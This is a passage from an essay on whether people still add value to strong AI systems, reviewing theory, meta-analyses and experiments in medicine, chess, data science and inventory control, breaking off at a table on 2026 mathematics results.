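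Enhancing the person has a limited benefit. If an implant or a drug raised the person's own accuracy to 95 percent, *r* would only have to exceed 5.2 times *s*, but the possible gain would still be less than one percentage point, because the person can correct only the mistakes the AI makes. The formula also leaves out the disadvantage of waiting for a human answer.

### Shared errors

Real errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and a doctor who learned from the textbooks in an AI's training data may share some of its mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same cases. For the 90 percent AI and the 80 percent person, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the cases where only the person is right from 8 percent to 4.4 percent. The possible gain nearly halves, and *r* now has to exceed 3.3 times *s*.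 At a correlation of about 0.67, the person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong and can't correct any of its errors.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured this overlap by giving the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 people recruited online. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI got 68.9 percent right, and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 8.9 percent, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.3 between their errors. Some of the overlap may be an artefact, since participants could consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.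 The participants were also not experts, who might have made different mistakes.

Other AIs may be worse than people as an independent check on an AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These models are older, but newer ones may be no more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among more accurate models. This is a reason to keep a person in the system even if a second AI would be more accurate than the person.

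Very close coupling may lead a person to make the same mistakes as the AI, whether they think with the AI's help all day or through a device that shapes the thinking itself. Merger would then raise the person's accuracy but remove the independence that made them useful as a check.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate the exact correlation above which no team can beat its better member. Their threshold is an approximation for parties who do little better than guessing, and it doesn't apply to teams that reach new answers by discussion. For two parties who are each right 80 percent of the time, their formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula can't be used to predict what people add to a strong AI.

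### Information that the AI lacks

A person is more likely to improve on AI alone if they have information the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, even if it generally predicts cinema visits better than the observer does.

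Overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether a person is useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who sees everything the algorithm sees and one further fact. The expert may weigh this information so badly that their predictions are much less accurate than the algorithm's, but those predictions still contain information that no algorithm could extract from its own data. Suppose a doctor notices something decisive that isn't in the file in 4 of every 100 cases, and the AI is wrong in 2 of those 4. If the doctor overrules the AI only in those 2 cases, the team's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than the AI's alone, however poor the doctor's judgement is in the other 96.

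In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks. They group cases that the algorithm can't tell apart and check whether the expert's opinion still predicts the outcome within a group. If it does, the expert must be using information the algorithm doesn't have. They found that they could identify in advance some cases where human judgement could improve the algorithm's predictions, even when the algorithm was better on average. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore recommends asking whether human judgement improves on the best algorithm an organisation could actually use, which may be much worse than the best one imaginable.

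This advantage comes more from where the person is than from the person's brain. The doctor has it because he is in the room, so a hospital can pass some of it to the AI by adding a camera and a microphone, or by asking the doctor to type in what he noticed.

### Human correction

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, dropped the assumption of independent errors and proved a general condition for synergy, in which the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The condition is human correction, which holds if the AI is more often wrong than right in the cases where the person overrules it. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions and makes two assumptions:

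- The AI is more accurate than the person.
- When the person and the AI agree, the team gives the answer they agree on.

Under these assumptions, there is synergy exactly when human correction holds.

The team's answer differs from the AI's only when the person overrules the AI, so the team beats the AI if and only if correct overrulings outnumber harmful ones. A team that beats the AI must also beat the person, because the AI was the stronger of the two. When errors are independent, human correction means that *r* · *h*(1 − *a*) is larger than *s* · *a*(1 − *h*), which is the same as a positive gain.

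The theorem is close to an accounting identity, and it can't be used to predict whether a particular person will manage to correct a particular AI. But it shows that an employer who wants to know whether a person improves a strong AI's results only needs to tally the cases where the person overrules it. The employer can ignore how often the person agrees with the AI and how accurate the person is alone.

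### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues tallied this for seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI, and the other two, the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies, used real ones.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Correct overrulings | Harmful overrulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
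| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 954 | 251 |

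The three scores in bold are the cases of synergy, and in all three the clinicians were slightly stronger than the AI. In the other four cases, the AI was stronger and the clinicians' corrections failed to improve on it. So none of the seven shows people improving on an AI that was better than they were, which merged humans would have to do.

The knee scans show how a team of specialists with a good AI can do worse than the AI alone. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 readings. The radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 440 of these, and were right in 202 and wrong in 238, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They lost another 10 by departing from diagnoses they and the AI had agreed on. Over 1,548 readings, those 46 lost answers account for the drop from the AI's 80 percent to the team's 77 percent.

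When the radiologists and the AI disagreed and only the radiologists were right (223 cases), they kept their answer 91 percent of the time (*r* = 0.91). But when only the AI was right (284 cases), they still kept their answer 84 percent of the time (*s* = 0.84). If they had switched to the AI's answer in 50 more of those 284 cases, and still kept their own answer as often when only they were right, the team would have beaten the AI.

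### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely on a strong AI, become less willing to correct it, and stop looking for its mistakes. The team then loses what they could have added.

In the four failures, clinicians appear to have lost to the AI through stubbornness rather than deference, though deference may well happen in workplaces. They kept 85 to 91 percent of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but they also kept 59 to 84 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They may have been stubborn because they had already committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer.

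Two of the endoscopy tasks suggest that the strength of the AI is a simpler explanation. In the inflammatory lesion task, clinicians were 1.29 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. In the ulcerative colitis task, the ratio was only 1.17, so clinicians were worse at telling when to overrule the AI, yet that team achieved synergy and the lesion team did not. The lesion team had a stronger AI and needed a ratio of at least 1.35 to achieve synergy, while the colitis team needed only 0.82. A stronger AI can therefore prevent synergy by raising the ratio a team needs, even if the person's behavior doesn't change.

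An implant might reduce stubbornness by giving a person the AI's reasons before they settle on an answer. But a person who never forms a separate opinion can't overrule the AI, so *r* would fall along with *s*.

### The person as referee

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning a person's and an AI's probabilities into a yes or no, such as trusting whichever is more confident, will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. This holds even when both are calibrated, which means that of all the cases to which either gives a 70 percent chance, 70 percent turn out to be positive. The rule can fail because a doctor who is right in 95 percent of the cases where she feels 95 percent sure may be right much less often in those where the AI disagrees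 with her.

Their theorem is about guarantees, so a rule that fails this test can still work well in most settings. It also leaves one safe exception, in which a calibrated party who is completely certain can always overrule the other. A person could therefore let the AI decide by default and step in only for obvious errors, like the observer who knows about the broken leg. Beyond that, Peng and colleagues say, a team needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers are related.

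Xu and colleagues had some data of this kind and still gained almost nothing. Always choosing correctly between the AI's answers and the people's would have raised the score from 68.9 percent to 77.8 percent. They tuned rules that made this choice using both sides' stated confidence. The best rule scored 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The rules left at least 93 percent of the questions to the AI. On the questions about deceptive assistants, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

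In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied the referee's job in chess, using a program in place of the human. This program was Maia, a model trained only on human games, which plays like a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. Neither program was allowed to calculate ahead. If they recommended the same move, the team played it, and if they differed, a "manager" chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish. The table shows the results for partners of about equal strength.

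| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with an expert manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" manager | 0.80 |

The oracle played out the game after each of the two moves, with the better partner continuing against an exact copy of the opponent. It then picked the move that led to the better result. Its score shows that combining the two partners' moves well was enough to play far better than either partner did. But no real referee could know every reply in advance, so much of that gain can't be achieved in practice.

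The expert was a stronger version of Stockfish, which rated the two moves and chose the better one. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.94 alone, but it raised the team's score only to 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which the expert rates a move as if an expert will play the rest of the game, and so sends its weaker partners into positions they can't handle.

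The trained manager was a neural network that learned from the results of games which partner to choose in which positions. It beat the expert even though nobody taught it the rules and it didn't see the moves it was choosing between. The researchers found that it paid more attention to pieces under attack, so it had learned some chess, but they found no sign that it was predicting the partners' moves. They also tried replacing it with a simple weighted score of familiar features, such as material and the number of squares the king can move to. That version always chose the same partner and gained nothing.

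These results help explain why stronger chess players had no advantage in centaur tournaments. A referee needs to know the partners' weaknesses, and skill at the game is a poor substitute for that knowledge. The results also suggest a merged person might become a good referee through long experience with one AI. But the network needed thousands of games with clear results, and learned about only one pair of partners against one opponent. A person whose AI is updated every few months may never get that much practice with the same one.

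The gains also shrank as the partners became less equal. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. With the first, both the expert and the trained manager still achieved some synergy, and this time the expert did better. With the other two, neither achieved any. The oracle still achieved large gains, which came from a few positions where Maia's move mattered a great deal. Without the oracle's foreknowledge, the expert and the manager could not tell which positions those were.

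*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues that makes the same point in general terms. If the team's error rate on each kind of case falls between the person's and the AI's, and the AI is at least as good as the person on every kind, the team can't beat the AI. To improve on the AI alone, the team needs a person who is better at some kind of case that somebody can recognise beforehand.

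The chess simulation involved no real people, and a human centaur can do more than choose between two moves. But the usual reason to include a person in the team is their judgement about when to trust the machine, and in the simulation a program made that judgement. If programs turn out to be better than people at choosing between opinions, a merged person would supply one of the two opinions and software would make the decision.

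### Combining evidence instead of choosing an answer

A referee who picks one of two answers can never beat the better of the two on any question. Ferrario proves that this limit also holds for longer chains of people and AIs, as long as every step only selects from the answers already given. A team can exceed the limit only by producing an answer that none of its members started with.

Adding a person sometimes improves on AI alone, at least when the AIs make many mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AIs. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Picking the best AI answer to each question would have given about three quarters. The teams scored 81.7 percent, so the people must have contributed correct answers of their own, either from their first guess or by working something out from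 what the AIs had written.

Adding a person can improve on AI alone even for a yes-or-no question, if the partners share their evidence as well as their verdicts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, relying on different evidence, each raise the alarm for 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. After one alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5 percent, so neither would start treatment alone, and a referee who saw only their two verdicts of "don't treat" would send the patient home. Combining the two alarms raises the chance to 83.1 percent.

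This is a better theoretical argument for close coupling than speed. If the link carried the AI's evidence as well as its conclusion, a merged person could reach answers that neither the human nor the AI would reach alone.

The person would still have to combine the evidence correctly. If the doctor and the AI both raised the alarm because of the same blood test, the second alarm adds very little, but people tend to treat it as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and model what it costs. They define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is higher the more narrowly it pins down the answer. With precision τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's, the average squared errors are

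AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

Person with AI: 1 / *T* + 2λτ_A / *T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The λ term is the penalty for overlap, including the double counting. If τ₀ and τ_H are equal and the overlap is 0.1, the AI alone overtakes the team once its evidence is 5.7 times as precise as the person's. At an overlap of 0.45, 1.5 times as precise is enough. Above an overlap of 0.75, the team does not win at any level of AI.

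Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But an AI that runs out of new evidence may never reach the threshold, and a person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something, however strong the AI became. In this model, AI replaces people because they misuse what they know, so training or a well-designed interface could delay that.

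Software could also combine the person's judgment with the AI's. Alur and colleagues' method takes the expert's opinion as an input to the algorithm and uses it only for the kinds of cases where it has proved informative. The person then improves the result without having the final say.

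## Experiments: human-AI teams measured against AI alone

An experiment can test for synergy only if it also measures the AI working alone, and most don't. The largest review of the subject covers 451 experiments with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Only 54 of them measured AI alone, so the rest can show only augmentation.

### Average results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each had scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Most of them used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments and updates the pooled result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports on the system's October 2026 run, which covers 420 papers on generative AI and 1,955 comparisons.

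The experiments measured accuracy, speed, creative quality and other things, so both reviews convert the results to a common unit called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. If people working alone average 60 points, people with AI average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI does better than about 69 percent of people without it.

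| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the second row | 370 | 171 |

In both reviews, human-AI teams on average did better than humans alone (augmentation) but worse than the human or the AI, whichever did better alone (no synergy). Thomas Malone called the lack of synergy "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

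The larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that teams are falling further behind, because the two reviews share almost no experiments and their margins of error overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026). The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because it measures them against whichever scored higher, the person or the AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is probably partly luck.

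Results varied widely in both reviews, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform. In the 2026 review, about 94 percent of the variation in the shortfall came from real differences between experiments, and the rest came from chance. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

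AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 review, including going through 15,495 records, choosing the papers and copying out the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Another agent, built on a different company's model, checked a further 30 per stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Only 54 experiments measured AI alone, so a few wrongly included papers could shift the result, but the 2024 review, which people carried out, found a result in the same direction.

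### When the person is the stronger partner

The averages combine gains and losses. In the 2024 review, teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the review shows the difference clearly because it kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

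| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The relative accuracy of people and AI could also explain the results, even if people's judgement about when to trust it didn't differ. With the bird images, participants could have beaten the AI by ignoring it. With the hotel reviews, if errors were independent, participants had to be 2.2 times as ready to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right in order to beat it. The seven clinical datasets showed the same pattern. Merged humans would be joined to a stronger AI, so the losses are more relevant to them than the gains.

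In the 2024 review, teams fell short when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but came out ahead when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The creative result rested on only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance. Malone told MIT Sloan that it would be wrong to give up on collaboration, partly because generative AI looked promising. The 2026 review covers only generative AI and still finds an average shortfall, so the move to generative AI has not been enough by itself to close the gap.

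Dividing the labour may help more. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. By 2026 there were enough such experiments to compare with the others, and dividing the labour was associated with both more augmentation and better results relative to the stronger party alone. This evidence is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

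In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 percent of them. Seeing the AI's output didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose Harvard laboratory ran the study, proposed a division of labor at a 2026 conference. The AI would read the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This might well work better than either the AI or clinicians alone. It would also leave people out of the cases the AI was confident about, and the share of such cases would grow if the AI improved.

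### Data science with ten days to work

In some experiments, human-AI teams have outperformed AI alone. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in October 2025 in which 29 teams tackled 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as which patients would return to hospital and which insurance claims were fraudulent. Teams of up to four people could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same problems to AI systems working alone and calculated where each would have finished. The best of them, a data-analysis agent called MorphMind running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, would have come ninth.

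A team's score was the average of its rankings on each problem, where the best entry got 1 and the worst got close to 0. The winning team scored 0.860 and MorphMind 0.510. The median team scored 0.156, largely because a team got zero for any problem it skipped. So MorphMind's lead over the lower-placed teams doesn't show that it did better work on the problems they attempted.

The competitors' reports describe what people added. In the healthcare problems, several compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data alone did not reveal. Some found that elaborate methods proposed by the AI lowered their scores, and rejected them. Others chose a model that scored slightly worse in testing because they suspected that the top-scoring one fitted the test data too closely. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing the AI step by step.

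MorphMind had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days and could submit up to 100 attempts per problem. Luo and colleagues also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly. They moved information that affected the answer from the main table into photographs, documents and other files, then checked that methods using only the table fell short. Information is often scattered this way in real jobs, but the design favours people over agents that tend to use standard methods.

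The researchers conclude that collaboration beats either people or AI alone, but they did not test a group of people working without AI. That omission matters little here, because merged humans would compete against AI working alone. The time limit matters more, because the best teams beat an agent that stopped after ten minutes, and the competition did not test how the same agent would have done with ten days.

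### Running a shop's stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had people and AI play the same game. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of three products, one at a time. In each period they decided how many units to order, earned a profit on every sale and paid to store whatever was left. A standard formula suggested an order, but it assumed a known delivery time and based its forecast on past demand. A language model could adjust the formula's suggestion using information about the product and the season.

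The score is the profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A language model that saw the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| A person who saw both suggestions and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

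People who saw both suggestions scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two baselines, the language model alone and people without it. This is synergy, although the people without the language model still had the formula to help them.

People helped most visibly when deliveries went missing. Some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way, so its orders were too small. The language model sometimes detected this, and when it didn't, the participants often ordered more. They also cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn. Baek and colleagues point out that the model uses the same kind of reasoning to improve on the formula. People added something because they made different mistakes from the model when reasoning this way, and a model that reliably detected missing deliveries would leave them less to do.

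In the bottom row of the table, people who gave only occasional guidance did no better than the model did by itself. They gained only when they made every decision themselves, which may not be practical alongside a much faster AI. This suggests that merged humans might not stay competitive by setting the direction and leaving the details to AI. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or a better way of passing on guidance could change this.

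An average gain can also arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the group's average can exceed both the average solo score and the AI's, though no player beats the higher of their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many players gained from teamwork. Suppose 80 percent of players would fall below some score even if each received the higher of their own solo score and the AI's, but only 40 percent of teams fall below it. Teamwork must then have lifted at least 40 percent of players past that score. By this method, at least 30 to 60 percent of players gained, depending on the product.

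Luck probably accounts for part of this. The benchmark is the AI's average over 100 runs, and the AI playing alone will beat that average in many of them. By the same strict standard, the average gain per person was clearly positive for only one of the three products and slightly negative for another. The experiment is good evidence that people can add to an AI that overlooks things, but three products are too few to show how often this happens.

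### Diagnoses pooled by formula

The best evidence that people can improve on a stronger AI comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The researchers used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 diagnoses doctors had already given. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

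The doctors and the models never saw each other's answers. A formula combined their ranked lists of diagnoses by giving one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy, with a separate weight for each model and a single weight for all doctors. The diagnosis with the most total points came first on the combined list.

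Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the five combined did better than 85 percent of doctors. Adding a single doctor still improved the results of every model and of all five combined. Groups of several doctors and several models did best.

This worked because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a doctor still named it 30 to 38 percent of the time. Also, with tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers seldom match one another, so correct answers, which do match, collect more points. The models shared mistakes with one another more often than with doctors, which explains how one doctor could still help a group of five models.

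The result is an exception to the rule that teams lose when the AI is stronger. The formula is probably one reason, because it meant no doctor had to decide when to overrule a model, a step where many teams go wrong. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* quotes Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, as saying, "It’s not about replacing humans with machines." In this design, though, software takes over the final decision and people supply only opinions. Those opinions were valuable because the doctors formed them without the models.

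Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, leaving out both very common and very rare ones. The doctors also worked from text and had no patient to examine.

### Doctors who consult a chatbot

Doctors who use a chatbot and make the final decision themselves have usually done worse than the chatbot alone. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors had GPT-4, and the other half had only the usual reference works. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score for reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized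 Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. It also describes a trial with 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores for treatment decisions by 6.5 points, though each case took about two minutes longer.

Goh's trial prompted others to look for a better way for doctors and AI to work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work with GPT-4 as a teammate. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both assessments. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment first, and others had to give their own before seeing it.

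*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, could name up to three diagnoses. Those with AI help answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
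|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different cases and marking schemes. The AI alone scored highest in every row. The gap was smallest in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where it was small enough to be due to chance. (They report the AI's score as 90 percent in their summary and 87 percent in their results, and it is based on only 30 answers.) A careful design can therefore bring a team roughly level with the AI, but their trial shows no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's performance.

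In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors lost accuracy by holding on to their own opinions, as did the clinicians in the seven datasets. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Only one of 69 answers that were correct at first became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion.

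People also risk accepting an AI's advice too readily. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant that listened in raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis from 62 to 75 percent. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for doctors who couldn't. That difference may be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

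The simulated consultations were closer to real practice in that the assistant heard only what the doctor and patient said, so its advice depended on the doctor asking the right questions. In written cases, somebody has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, which removes a large part of a doctor's job. This may be why models look weaker in more realistic tests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat the human comparison group only a third of the time, and less often with realistic tasks and experienced clinicians. The AI-alone scores in the table therefore apply to diagnosis from a prepared file, and a hospital could not get them just by replacing its doctors with AI.

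### Whether people add less as models improve

The arithmetic of joint decisions implies that people have less to correct as AI gets better. A direct test would give the same people the same tasks with progressively stronger models. The Max Planck study comes close, because it added the same doctors to five models of different quality. The weakest model gained the most from the doctors and the strongest gained the least. The strongest still gained something, but it dates from 2024, and newer models may gain less.

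The trials with doctors can't settle the question, because they differed in their cases as much as in their models. Doctors trailed GPT-5 by about 20 points in the kidney trial and GPT-4 by 2 to 8 points in Everett's.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model chooses to involve a person. In a small maze with one piece for the model and one for a person, the team won as soon as either piece reached the target. Only one piece could move per turn, and the model decided whether to move its own piece or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction.

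The researchers first tested each model alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models solved 98 to 100 percent of the mazes, while Command R, an older model, solved 22 percent. The models then played 480 games with people. In each game, the person's piece started two steps closer to the target than the model's, two steps further away, or at the same distance. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first turn.

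| Model | Person further away | Same distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models used the person when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. Command R involved people more often when they had no advantage, and without any sensible pattern. So a capable model may rarely turn to people because they have nothing to add, not because it is a poor collaborator.

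The person's contribution here was a piece that stood closer to the target. The model had a view of the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own piece, and the model always suggested a direction on first turns. Better reasoning would not have moved the model's piece two steps forward, so the person would keep this advantage however much the model improved. A doctor has a similar advantage from being in the room with the patient. People's advantages in the stock game might not last, because a better model could learn to detect missing deliveries.

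The maze experiment can't show how fast human advantages disappear, because Li and colleagues fixed the size of the advantage themselves. The study was also small, with four models, one game, and four of the researchers as the human players.

### How a merged person would differ

Participants in these experiments had very little practice with their AI, whereas a merged person would have years. The doctors in Everett's trial each worked through about four cases in a single session, and the players in the stock game used each arrangement once. Preparation seems to matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71 percent with it, compared with 43 percent for doctors without it. That gain is several times larger than in most such trials, but it is over unaided doctors, not over the AI alone.

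Working with an AI for a long time could also weaken the person's own contribution. In the kidney trial, doctors who knew they would get an AI suggestion were right in 25 percent of cases before they saw it, compared with 37 percent for doctors who got no suggestions. The doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Those expecting a suggestion may have tried less hard. People who always have an AI available might stop forming the independent opinions that made the doctors useful in the Max Planck study.

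The models in these experiments were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The Max Planck study came out in June 2025 with models from 2024 and earlier. Vaccaro and colleagues accept only peer-reviewed papers, which adds to the delay. The agents that read those papers for them ran on GPT-6 Astra, a later generation than any model in the competition or the medical trials. Stronger models are harder to improve on, so the published results probably overstate how well human-AI teams would do against newer models working alone.

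The reviews may understate what a merged person could do. The 2024 review included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone. If merged people could do things that neither could do separately, experiments of this kind would not detect it.

The participants had no brain link and exchanged information with the AI by reading, typing or talking. A faster link would not have helped the kidney doctors, who saw the correct diagnosis and rejected it more than half the time. They might have accepted it if they had been able to grasp the AI's reasons as directly as their own. Studies of whether teams do better when the AI explains its answers come closest to testing this. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor statements of confidence made a clear difference. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which suggests that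 language models' explanations are more useful than those of older systems. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped teams catch up with the AI.

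## Observed practice: what people still contribute to AI-led research and software

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and graded the answers, so participants could help only with producing the answers. In research and much office work, someone also has to choose the question, find an approach and decide whether the result is good. If chess is a poor guide because it is a closed game, we would expect people to keep a larger role in open-ended work.

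Mathematics tests half of that objection. A mathematician can approach a problem with ideas from any branch of the subject, but a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check one written in Lean, a language that spells out every logical step. People who develop AI for mathematics therefore get feedback as clear as chess programmers do.

### Who did what in the 2026 results

In May 2026, for the first time, a language model settled a fairly famous conjecture. Six months later a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). People and models divided the work differently in the two cases.

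| Result | Who chose the problem | Where the approach came from | Who worked out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
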